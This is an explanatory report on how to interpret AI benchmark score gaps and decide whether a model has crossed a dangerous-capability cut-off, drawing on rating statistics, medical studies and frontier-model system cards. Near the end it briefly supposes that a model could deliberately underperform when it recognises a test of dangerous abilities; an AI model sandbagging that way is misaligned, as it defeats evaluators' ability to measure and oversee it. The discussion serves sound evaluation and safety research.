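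Most of these thresholds are higher than the 2.34 BLEU and 0.56 COMET-22 of Kocmi and colleagues because they require a statistically significant human preference, while pairwise accuracy only requires the metric and the raters to favour the same system. If raters prefer system A by 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.3, and BLEU also favours A, the pair counts as agreement even though the human difference is far from statistically significant. The WMT systems also came from different teams, and BLEU is least reliable for comparing such systems.

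The WMT standard also has a weakness, because whether human ratings differ significantly depends on how many translations people rated. Ten times as many ratings would lower all the human thresholds without changing what readers notice, so neither 2.34 nor 5.4 is the true size of a noticeable gap. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, offer a compromise called soft pairwise accuracy, which takes into account how statistically certain the human and metric rankings are for each pair of systems. WMT adopted it in 2024 as its official measure for comparing metrics at the level of whole systems.

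### Ratings made from human votes

For chatbots, researchers can use a scale that consists of human preferences from the start. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

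| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 25 | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

This is the same logistic curve as in the earlier sections, in different units. Arena operators now usually estimate the ratings with the Bradley–Terry method, which fits all the votes at once. The original Elo method updates the ratings after every vote, so the order of the votes affects the result (*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, 2026).

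A rating gap has a clearer meaning than a benchmark gap. At 25 points, the better model wins about 54 of 100 comparisons and loses 46, counting each tie as half a win. Someone using only one of the two models would be unlikely to notice, and it takes about 1,500 votes to show reliably that such a gap exists. At 100 points, the better model wins nearly two comparisons out of three, which a person who tried both for a few days might well notice. The rating formula doesn't show where between these two gaps people start to notice a difference, because it gives only how often a model wins, and every win could be by a small margin.

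Votes also reflect things other than ability. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each spent up to six days training a chat model from the same starting point, and people then compared the models' answers in blind votes. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The best and worst models were 365 rating points apart, but 208 after a statistical correction for length and formatting. The correction lowers the expected win rate of the best model over the worst from 89% to 77%. Anyone who sets a threshold in rating points should therefore say whether it applies before or after such a correction.

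The ratings are also averages over many people. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. With Elo, the users' rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking, ranging from −0.32 to 0.90. With Bradley–Terry, the average was only 0.04. The paper suggests that Bradley–Terry may capture individual tastes better, but a single user casts far fewer votes than the whole group, so chance could explain much of the disagreement. Still, a model that wins 54% of all votes may well lose most of the votes of some users.

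A small sample of votes can roughly rank models without showing how far apart they are. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark about how models misuse what they remember about a user, compared its automatic failure rates with 150 human ratings of eight models. The correlations were close to −0.9, so models that failed more often tended to be less popular, but the paper warns against interpreting the size of the rating gaps. Replacing the voters with a language model is cheaper but adds its own errors. In *JudgeArena* (2026), ratings from an automatic judge were off by an average of 54 points per model, more than twice the size of a 25-point gap.

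### Whether benchmark gaps predict preferences

Most developers report benchmark scores rather than votes, so it would be useful to know how many benchmark points a model must lead by before people prefer it. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared scores on 160 benchmarks with the judgements of 2,104 paid annotators, who rated Llama 2 Chat models against GPT-3.5 on over 13,000 prompts and conversations. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings of these older models. The exceptions included ratings of safety and of behaviour under adversarial prompts, which tended to get worse as benchmark scores rose.

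But the study covered only four models, all from one family, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Almost any two measures that improve with size would correlate across these models, and two unrelated rankings of four models would match perfectly one time in 24. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample limits how far their predictions generalise. The results support using benchmarks to tell a very large model from a small one, but they don't show what a three-point gap between two similar models means.

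*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compares multilingual test scores with LMArena ratings for three open models chosen for their similar strength, each with and without extended reasoning. The rank correlation between scores and ratings was −0.09 for a translated mathematics contest and −0.26 for a test of regional knowledge. Reasoning greatly raised scores on both tests, yet users often liked the reasoning versions no better. Scores on the translated mathematics contest had a 0.94 correlation with scores on an English one, which suggests that the translated test measures mathematics far more than command of languages.

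Their own benchmark tests whether a model can translate a text into another language and back without losing its meaning. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the user ratings. With only six model variants, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the 0.94 is significant, but the two low correlations are too imprecise to rule out a relationship.

*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used the same pairwise accuracy measure as the translation researchers in a much larger study, with standard benchmark results for more than 4,000 models. For pairs of models with at least 70 billion parameters, the combined benchmark score matched the preferred order only 48% to 57% of the time, depending on the kind of preference. Giving more weight to the questions that best predicted preferences among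 smaller models raised this to between 62% and 78%. The preferences came from reward models, which are trained to imitate human or AI judgements, so the study shows that ordinary averages can predict a given preference poorly but not what people would notice.

Huang and colleagues used real voters and much newer models. They measured each model's benchmark progress as the share of the distance it had covered between the untrained starting model and NVIDIA's own trained version:

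progress = 100 × (model's score − starting score) / (NVIDIA's score − starting score)

A model's overall progress, measured as its median over 12 benchmarks, had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. Correlations for single benchmarks varied widely, with 0.95 for WildBench, on which a language model judges chat answers, and only 0.10 for the AIME 2026 mathematics contest. The model trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7% on AIME, against 21.7% for NVIDIA's version with reasoning switched off. Despite this 45-point lead, voters ranked it eighth of the ten models. It reasoned at such length that it sometimes reached its length limit and was forced to answer.

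Their published figures are detailed enough to repeat the translation analysis on a small scale. The ten models form 45 pairs, and one pair is tied on progress. The table sorts the other 44 by the gap in progress and shows how often the model with more progress also had the higher rating after correction for style.

| Gap in benchmark progress | Pairs in the same order | Share |
|---|---|---|
| under 10 points | 11 of 18 | 61% |
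| 10 to 16 points | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| 17 points or more | 13 of 13 | 100% |

As in translation, agreement rises with the size of the gap. A three-point gap would fall in the top row, where agreement is not far above chance. The sample is tiny, though, and nine of the 13 pairs in the bottom row involve one model, which GPT-6 Astra trained. A different set of benchmarks would give different thresholds.

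Changes over time were even harder to predict. After the first round of votes, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The typical model gained 2 points of benchmark progress and 28 rating points relative to NVIDIA's version, but across the ten models these two changes were unrelated (correlation −0.19). The model with the largest rating gain, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose 172 points relative to NVIDIA's version while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The correction for length should remove some of that effect, but 61 tokens is only a few sentences, and voters may have had good reason to want more.

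Tests that resemble what people ask for seem to predict their preferences better. The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) had people compare answers in Estonian, and their preferences correlated at 0.86 with scores on school exams and at 0.80 with scores on defining words. These correlations describe how well two orderings match across a whole group of models, not how large a score gap must be before people notice it. If the group includes models that differ widely, the correlation can be high even if no one can tell apart models ranked next to each other.

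### When people have to act on the answers

People can prefer an answer without being helped by it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to look for help however they normally would. Each group produced 600 responses.

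| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

When the models in the study worked alone, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 48.8%, a gap of 16 points. That gap nearly disappeared when people used the models. Judging by the reported test results, both groups of users scored within about two points of the control group. GPT-4o would have counted as the better choice under any gap threshold below 16 points, but its users would have gained little or nothing from it.

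Part of the loss arose in the conversations. In 16 of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues examined closely, users left important symptoms out of their first message. Across the whole study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, much less often than when they had the full description. Users then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions, about a third of which were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. In an extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

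Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on licensing exams with a pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people.

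Exam scores remain an unreliable guide to how well users will do, despite two limitations of the study. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also imagining an illness rather than having one. A developer would still have to test a newer model with real people to know whether the problem had gone away.

### Anchoring a gap in human judgement

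Clinical researchers have long had a similar problem with questionnaires. A drug may lower patients' average pain score by 3 points out of 100, and a large trial will show that the reduction is real, but patients may not care about 3 points. Researchers therefore look for the minimal important difference, the smallest change in a score that patients consider worthwhile.

A common way to find the minimal important difference is to ask patients a second, simpler question, called an anchor, about whether they feel worse, about the same, a little better or much better. Suppose those who answer "a little better" improved by an average of 12 points on the questionnaire, and those who answer "about the same" improved by 3. The researchers might then set the difference at 12 points, or at 9 if they subtract the change in the "about the same" group. Choosing between the two is a matter of judgement,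 but both figures come from what patients reported.

A developer could do something similar with models. For many pairs of models, it would show users both models' answers to their own requests and ask whether one model's answers are about the same as the other's, a little better or much better. The typical benchmark gap in the pairs that users call "a little better" would be the gap threshold for that benchmark and that kind of user. Asking only which answer is better is not enough, because users then have to choose even when the difference doesn't matter.

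The data of Huang and colleagues allow a rough illustration. Suppose users had said that a new model was worth switching to if it won 60% of comparisons. That corresponds to a rating gap of

400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4) = 70 points

A straight line through the ten models' results rises by about 3.4 rating points for each point of benchmark progress, so the threshold would be about 21 points of progress. This figure is very uncertain because a typical model lies about 45 rating points off the line, so two models 21 points of progress apart could easily be level in the votes. The calculation would be meaningless for AIME, because its scores barely move with the anchor (a correlation of 0.10) and so no gap between them can stand for a difference that people notice.

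The minimal important difference on a clinical questionnaire often depends on how ill the patients were at the start, and patients may be more sensitive to getting worse than to getting better. Both patterns could well apply to AI models. Users who depend on a model for their work might notice a two-point loss more than a two-point gain. The minimal important difference is also a group average, so it does not show what any one person would notice.

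The right anchor depends on the decision. Preferences suit the choice of a chatbot, but in a case like the medical study, the anchor should be whether people made better decisions. For a dangerous skill, it should be how much more people can do with the model's help, which uplift trials try to measure.

Human performance can also help set a threshold. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) used it to set one for deciding whether a model can hear frustration in a speaker's voice. Ten people made the same judgement, and their sensitivity was the rate at which they correctly reported the tone minus the rate of false alarms. Nine of them had a sensitivity of 26 to 38 points, clearly better than chance, and the tenth had 8. The paper set the threshold at 10 points, so that the nine count as hearing the frustration and the tenth does not. The best model reached 3.4.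 The paper reports that its classification of all eight models would be the same at any threshold from 3.4 to 40.6 points. A developer who picks a threshold for score gaps could also check whether other thresholds would change the result.

The main obstacle to all of this is the cost of human ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes a way to reduce it. People rate both systems on a small sample of texts, while an automatic metric scores them on a much larger set. The method measures how far the metric's gaps differ from the human ones on the small sample, then uses that difference to correct the metric's gap on the large set. The corrected gap is on the human scale and is unbiased even if the metric is biased. The share of ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and metric gaps on individual texts, so a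 correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the ratings and a correlation of 0.1 saves about 1%.

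## Deciding whether a model has crossed a cut-off

Deciding whether a model has crossed a cut-off requires a rule as well as a score and its confidence interval. If a model scores 45% against a cut-off of 50%, with an interval from 38% to 52%, the rule determines whether that counts as below. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the score, based on whether it would be worse to miss a crossing or to report one that hasn't happened.

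### Three rules and the errors they limit

Suppose a high score is a sign of danger. The simplest rule compares the score with the cut-off and ignores the interval. Under a rule-out, the evaluator declares the model below the cut-off only if the upper end of the interval is below it. A rule-in instead requires the lower end of the interval to be above the cut-off before the evaluator declares the model above it.

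| Rule | Mistake it limits | Who pays for the other mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | neither | the developer or the public, depending on luck |
| Rule-out | clearing a model that is really above the cut-off | the developer and its users, through unneeded safeguards and delays |
| Rule-in | raising the alarm about a model that is really below the cut-off | the public, through a dangerous model without safeguards |

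With a 95% interval, the chance of wrongly ruling a model out is at most about 2.5%, as is the chance of wrongly ruling one in, because the remaining 5% is split between the interval's two ends.

Laboratories that check products against legal limits have the same problem. JCGM (2012), an international guide to measurement, calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The testing company TÜV Rheinland warns that comparing only the result with the limit can give the wrong verdict up to 50% of the time when the result is at or near the limit. UKAS, which accredits British laboratories, explains in an appendix to *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) why this comparison cannot by itself define a valid decision rule.

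JCGM also gives a formula for the probability that the true value is below an upper limit:

probability = Φ((limit − result) / standard error)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard errors above its centre. The formula assumes the evaluator knew little about the model's true score before measuring it. For the model that scored 45%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, the probability that the true score is below the cut-off is about 92%. A rule requiring 90% confidence would clear this model, but one based on a 95% interval would not.

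If the interval contains the cut-off, the result is undecided. Epstein (2026) included this outcome in the decision rule for *AusClinBench* before testing any model. The benchmark covers the rules that Australian doctors must follow, so the danger is a low score. A model fails if its whole interval is below the cut-off and passes if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, more questions are needed. The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 of 137 questions right (92.7%), and its interval of 87.1% to 96.0% contains the 95% cut-off. Showing that the model is below 95% would take about 350 questions at the same score.

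Epstein originally set the cut-off at 90% but raised it to 95% after seeing the results, reasoning that one error in ten is too many in a clinic. Astra Pro is undecided at both levels, but the change affects Claude Opus 5.5, which has an interval of 79.4% to 90.9% and so is undecided at 90% and fails at 95%. Epstein discloses the change, but a cut-off gives less protection against wishful thinking if it can be moved after the results are known.

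### How test size moves the line

Under a rule-out or a rule-in, the score a model needs depends on the number of questions n as well as the cut-off c. With the Wilson interval described earlier, the lines are

rule-out below c − 1.96 × √(c(1 − c) / n)

rule-in above c + 1.96 × √(c(1 − c) / n)

The table applies these formulas to a 50% cut-off.

| Questions | Ruled out with at most | Undecided | Ruled in with at least |
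|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 14 right (33%) | 15 to 27 | 28 right (67%) |
| 100 | 40 right (40%) | 41 to 59 | 60 right (60%) |
| 500 | 228 right (45.6%) | 229 to 271 | 272 right (54.4%) |
| 2,000 | 956 right (47.8%) | 957 to 1,043 | 1,044 right (52.2%) |

A small test makes a rule-out strict. A model with a true score of 45% is below the cut-off, but it would be ruled out only about 9% of the time on 42 questions, compared with 62% on 500 and 99% on 2,000. A small test also makes a rule-in lenient. On 42 questions, a model with a true score of 55%, which is above the cut-off, would set off the alarm only about 9% of the time.

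A developer that has to rule out danger therefore benefits from a large, precise test, while one that has to act only if the test shows danger benefits from a small, noisy one. Comparing the score alone keeps the cut-off at 50% whatever the size of the test, but the model with a true score of 45% would still score above 50% by luck 21% of the time on 42 questions and 1% of the time on 500.

### Claude Opus 4 against its cut-offs

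In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide which safeguards two new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, needed, and mainly whether either required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections. For weapons, ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes most of its danger tests as rule-outs.

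One test had 33 questions about biological weapons. The cut-off was matching or beating experts on more than 80% of them, or at least 27. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, or 51.5%. The Wilson interval runs from 35.2% to 67.5%, which is entirely below the cut-off even though the test is small. The interval would also have been below the cut-off for any other score up to 21.

Anthropic considers this test's scores unreliable because people graded the answers. The cut-off also includes answers that match the experts', while the reported 17 are answers "better than experts". If Anthropic left out ties, the comparable figure could be higher, but the model would still need ten more questions to reach 27.

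Another test used 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified that should take a software engineer more than an hour. The cut-off was solving more than 50% of them, averaged over ten runs. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 problems, or 39.5%. Treating the problems as a sample of similar programming work gives an interval of 26% to 55%, which includes the cut-off. Anthropic correctly reports the score as below the cut-off, but the result doesn't statistically rule out a success rate above 50% on programming work in general.

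That interval is probably somewhat too wide, because it treats an average over ten runs as if it came from a single run. If half the variance in single answers came from run-to-run randomness, the interval would be 28.6% to 50.5%, which still just includes 50%. Problem-by-problem results would show how much narrower it should be.

The conclusion changes if the 42 problems are the whole domain, because only run-to-run variation then counts. This variation is greatest if every problem has the same chance of being solved, and even then the standard error is only

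√(0.395 × 0.605 / 420) = 2.4 points

The interval shrinks to 35% to 44%, and the rule-out succeeds. The table repeats the calculation for two later models, using results from Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. These calculations assume ten runs for each model.

| Model | Average solved | Score | Interval, problems as a sample | Widest interval, problems as the whole domain |
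|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | 26% to 55% | 35% to 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% | 30% to 59% | 39% to 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 33% to 61% | 42% to 51% |

Anthropic's cut-off refers to this list of problems, so the whole-domain interval is the right one for checking whether a model crossed it. But the list is a proxy for a broader ability, reliably completing most tasks that would take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours, and the problems are a non-random sample of those tasks. We can therefore be confident that Opus 4 solved less than half of the list, but not that it would have solved less than half of similar tasks.

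On a third test, a model had to write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. The cut-off was a 20% success rate. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials (33%, with an interval of 21% to 47%) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%, interval 15% to 46%). Both models scored above the cut-off, so the test could not rule out the ability for either, even though only Opus 4's interval is entirely above 20%. Anthropic therefore stopped using the test to rule out the ability.

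The result closest to a cut-off came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. The uplift, here the ratio of the two averages, was 2.53. Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk.

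Although 2.53 is below 2.8, Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out ASL-3. Each average has a margin of 13 points. Even if that margin is only the spread between individual participants, a rough calculation gives a 95% interval for the uplift of about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them.

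Anthropic explains that when a model crosses a rule-out cut-off, the test can no longer rule out the ability in question. This does not prove that the model is dangerous. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a set of AI research tasks with a cut-off of 0.6, so Anthropic relied on human judgement to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It concluded that the model could not, partly because none of 18 surveyed staff members believed that it could.

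### Safety margins and the size of the test

A developer can also choose to act at a set score below the cut-off. Engineers call the gap between the two a guard band. If 50% is the danger level, the developer might start adding safeguards at 40%. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends tests that measure ability both at the critical level and within a margin of it, which lets evaluators see when a model is approaching that level.

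A margin of 1.96 standard errors sets the same line as the rule-out formula and allows only for chance variation in the score. A developer may need a wider margin because the model could improve before the next test, or because users could find better ways to use it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that the safety margin has to reflect gaps and limitations in past evaluations and the chance that someone circumvents the safeguards.

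The margin also determines how large the test should be. For an 80% chance of ruling out a model that really is below the cut-off by a given margin, the number of questions is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × c(1 − c) / margin²

Determining which side of a 50% cut-off a model falls on takes about 200 questions if the model is 10 points from the cut-off, about 800 if it is 5 points away, and about 2,200 if it is 3 points away. A set of 42 problems is large enough only for models about 22 points or more below the cut-off, so it is too small for Opus 4, which was about 10 points below.

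### Showing that two models are about equally capable

Developers often argue that a new model is safe because it is no more capable than one they have already cleared. A statistically insignificant gap in scores doesn't show that the new model is no more capable, since a small test would miss most real differences. An equivalence test instead requires the evaluator to choose a margin in advance and show that the true gap is smaller than the margin in both directions. The evaluator usually checks that a 90% confidence interval for the gap fits entirely inside the margin, which is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

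Medical researchers often need to test for a difference in only one direction. In a non-inferiority trial, they test whether a new drug is worse than the old one by more than the margin, and it doesn't matter if the new drug is better. For a dangerous ability, the evaluator tests in the opposite direction and has to show that the new model is not better than the cleared one by more than the margin.

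Whether two models count as on par can depend on the margin, meaning the largest difference in scores allowed. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Anthropic would take a score on par with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence for a rule-out, but it set no margin. Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 ± 0.10 and Opus 4 scored 0.45 ± 0.08. If those are 95% margins of error, the 95% interval for Opus 4's improvement runs from −0.09 to +0.17. Opus 4 would then fail the on-par test with a margin of 0.05 and pass with one of 0.20.

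Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss gains that build up over several models. The reported scores on this test went from 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7 to 0.45 for Opus 4, 0.48 for Opus 4.1 and 0.52 for Opus 4.5. No step is larger than 0.05, but the total rise is 0.11. Anthropic recognised that gradual change can hide the crossing of a threshold and did not use the test as strong evidence. Comparing every new model with one fixed reference model would avoid this problem.

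These tests can require more questions than most benchmarks have. Suppose two equally good models answer the same questions, and on 20% of them only one model is right. With a three-point margin, the one-sided test needs about 1,400 questions to have an 80% chance of success, and the test for full equivalence needs about 1,900.

### Several cut-offs at once

Safety policies usually rely on several tests, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the individual cut-offs. Suppose five independent tests each have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If any one alarm is enough to trigger the policy, the chance of at least one false alarm is

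1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

Tests of related abilities tend to err together, so the overall false-alarm rate is usually between 5% and 23%. Lowering the rate to 1% per test would bring the overall rate back to about 5%, but each test would then miss dangerous models more often.

If a model has to cross the threshold on all five tests, false alarms almost disappear, but dangerous models can be missed. Suppose each test independently flags a dangerous model 80% of the time. All five would flag it only 33% of the time, while at least one would flag it more than 99.9% of the time. METR's template, in which one crossing ends the light regime, produces more false alarms but fewer misses.

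A developer that must rule out danger on every test does not need to correct for the number of tests. A dangerous model would be cleared only if it passed them all, which is no more likely than passing the test most likely to catch it. The correction matters when a developer can rely on whichever test gives the most favourable result. If each of five independent tests wrongly clears a dangerous model 5% of the time, at least one will do so 23% of the time.

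Anthropic used two kinds of rule for Opus 4, one requiring success on every task and the other requiring success on only one. On four biology tasks from LAB-Bench, a model reached the threshold only if it matched or beat humans on all four. Opus 4 did so on three but was far below humans at interpreting figures, so it stayed under the threshold. That rule makes sense if an attacker needs all four skills, but someone who can already read figures would not need the model's help with that one. On a test of designing viral DNA that evades the screening of DNA orders, success with one of ten pathogens would have reached the threshold, but no model succeeded with any.

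The number of cut-offs on a single test can also vary. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted as a rule-out, a score above 80% counted as a rule-in, and anything in between required further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, which Anthropic noted was below the rule-in threshold. Both scores were also above the rule-out threshold, so these tasks alone could not clear Sonnet 4. Anthropic also had expert reviews and the uplift trial to support its decision to release the model under the lower standard.

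A virology trial with PhD-level experts would have given an important signal about Opus 4.5 if the model had more than doubled their scores or reduced their critical errors below an average of 4.5 out of 18. With the model, the experts scored 1.97 times as high and averaged 5.8 critical errors. Since either condition was enough, a slightly higher score would have triggered the signal regardless of the errors.

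### One success or a success rate

A cut-off should also specify how many attempts a model gets. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Sonnet 4's 63.5% and Opus 4's 72% on the second virology task are pass@5 scores, which measure the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a pass@5 cut-off of 50% would correspond to a success rate of 13% per attempt, and a cut-off of 80% to 28%.

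Anthropic counts a puzzle in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts. A puzzle that the model solves in 10% of attempts would have a 96% chance of counting as solved. By this rule, Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 puzzles and Opus 4 solved 16, but these figures don't measure how reliably either model could repeat a success.

The right score to compare with the cut-off depends on whether an attacker can recognise a good answer. On the creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but reached 0.81 when Anthropic took its best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answer was correct. In hacking, an attacker can often see whether an attempt worked and try again, so the best of many attempts is more relevant.

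A single success can show that an ability exists. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes demonstrated abilities as a lower bound on what a model can do. But one success is weak evidence of how often a model will succeed. On a task that involved training a simulated four-legged robot, Opus 4 crossed the threshold in 1 of 30 trials, and the interval for its success rate runs from 0.6% to 17%.

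Many trials are needed to show that a model rarely does something. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* gives the example of a cut-off where a model can write working attack code 10% of the time. To be 95% confident that a model is below that rate, an evaluator would need 29 attempts without a success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that showing a harm rate is below 1 in 100 with the same confidence takes 299 trials without harm, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 200 is harder, and it would take 458 trials without harm to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate.

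### Errors that the interval leaves out

All these rules assume that any error in the model's score is random. The errors below, like a biased choice of questions, push results in one direction, and a larger test does not correct them.

Weak elicitation, a failure to get the best performance out of a model, makes scores too low. Barnett and Thiergart cite a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a certain kind of software flaw. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% when given one attempt and 100% when given several. No reasonable interval around 5% would have included either figure. Weak elicitation may also have lowered Opus 4's score on the AI research tasks, though to a lesser degree. Opus 4 scored 0.355, below the older Sonnet 3.7's 0.440, and Anthropic suggests that prompts tuned for the older model may explain some of the gap.

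Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. They allow an exception in principle for misuse, where evaluators can rule out a capability if they get more out of the model than attackers could. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training. The exception fails if attackers steal the model or have better methods, and it does not cover a model acting on its own. Evaluators who rule out a capability should therefore state which harness they used, how much effort they spent on elicitation and which attackers they considered.

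Contamination usually raises scores. In some of its computational biology tasks, Anthropic found that models could score very highly by recalling or looking up published results instead of doing the analysis. That can cause a false alarm if the danger lies in analysing new pathogens. On a test where a high score is reassuring, such as AusClinBench, the same problem would make a model look safer than it is.

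A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognises a test of dangerous abilities. Training it on correct examples may bring out the hidden ability, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this doesn't work for superhuman abilities, because nobody can supply the examples. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the result as an "unmeasurable error" in every claim about what the system can do. The safety argument it discusses therefore relies on controls that don't depend on measured ability, such as checking the code an agent produces.

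## What a cut-off says about risk

A model can cross a cut-off beyond statistical doubt and still be no more dangerous than before if the cut-off was chosen without evidence linking it to harm. Developers usually base a cut-off on the scores of human experts, the scores of earlier models, or their own judgement.

Experts' scores are an appealing basis for a cut-off because a model that does worse than experts cannot replace them. But people without expertise might still gain a great deal from such a model, so their own unaided scores would be a better reference. A cut-off can also be based on an earlier model's score. If the public has used that model for a year and nobody has traced an attack to it, a new model with the same score is probably tolerable too. This reasoning fails if attacks went undetected, or if the old model's safeguards prevented them and the new model's are weaker. Everything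 else is a matter of judgement, including how far below the experts' or the earlier model's score to set the cut-off.

### Six example cut-offs from xAI

In February 2025, xAI, which develops the Grok models, published a draft risk management framework with example cut-offs on six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills.

| Test | Example cut-off | Human reference score | Model reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
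| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 35.4% (best models, January 2025) |
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | none listed | 82.2% (GPT-4) |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% (experts) | none listed |
| BioLP-Bench | 20% | 38.4% (average expert) | none listed |
| Cybench | 30% | none listed | 35% (best model of 2024, ten attempts) |
| WMDP-Cyber | 50% | none listed | 55.3% (GPT-4) |

VCT consists of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. xAI left every actual cut-off as "X%", offered the numbers only as examples, and did not explain how it arrived at any of them.

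Existing models had already reached all six cut-offs when xAI published them. The table lists model scores for four of the cut-offs. The best models were above all four, and on VCT they scored more than twice the cut-off. OpenAI's o1-preview was well above the cut-offs on ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench.

It is also unclear what the cut-offs were supposed to limit. xAI wrote that safeguards are adequate only if Grok's benchmark scores stay within the thresholds. If Grok takes the tests with its safeguards switched on, a model that refuses every virology question scores zero and passes, however much virology it knows. If it takes them without safeguards, any model as capable as its competitors would have exceeded the thresholds, and under the draft its safeguards would have counted as inadequate no matter how good they were. xAI allowed for exceptions, for example if a model with strong hacking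 skills helped defenders more than attackers.

### Whether 15% and 65% mark equal risk

The cut-offs on VCT and WMDP-Bio would mark equal risk if a model that just reached one added as much expected harm as a model that just reached the other. Part of the gap between the 15% and 65% cut-offs comes from guessing. WMDP-Bio has four options per question, so correcting for guessing lowers 65% to 53%. The VCT scores in the table come from a format in which the test-taker must select every correct statement and no wrong one. With five statements, for example, random ticking would succeed only once in 32 tries, so the correction lowers 15% only to about 12%.

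The content of the questions matters more. Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real danger than WMDP, because VCT tests the practical know-how needed to make animal viruses and avoids questions an internet search could answer. Many WMDP questions remind them of a science quiz. They suggest this is because WMDP's builders wanted a tool for research on making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge.

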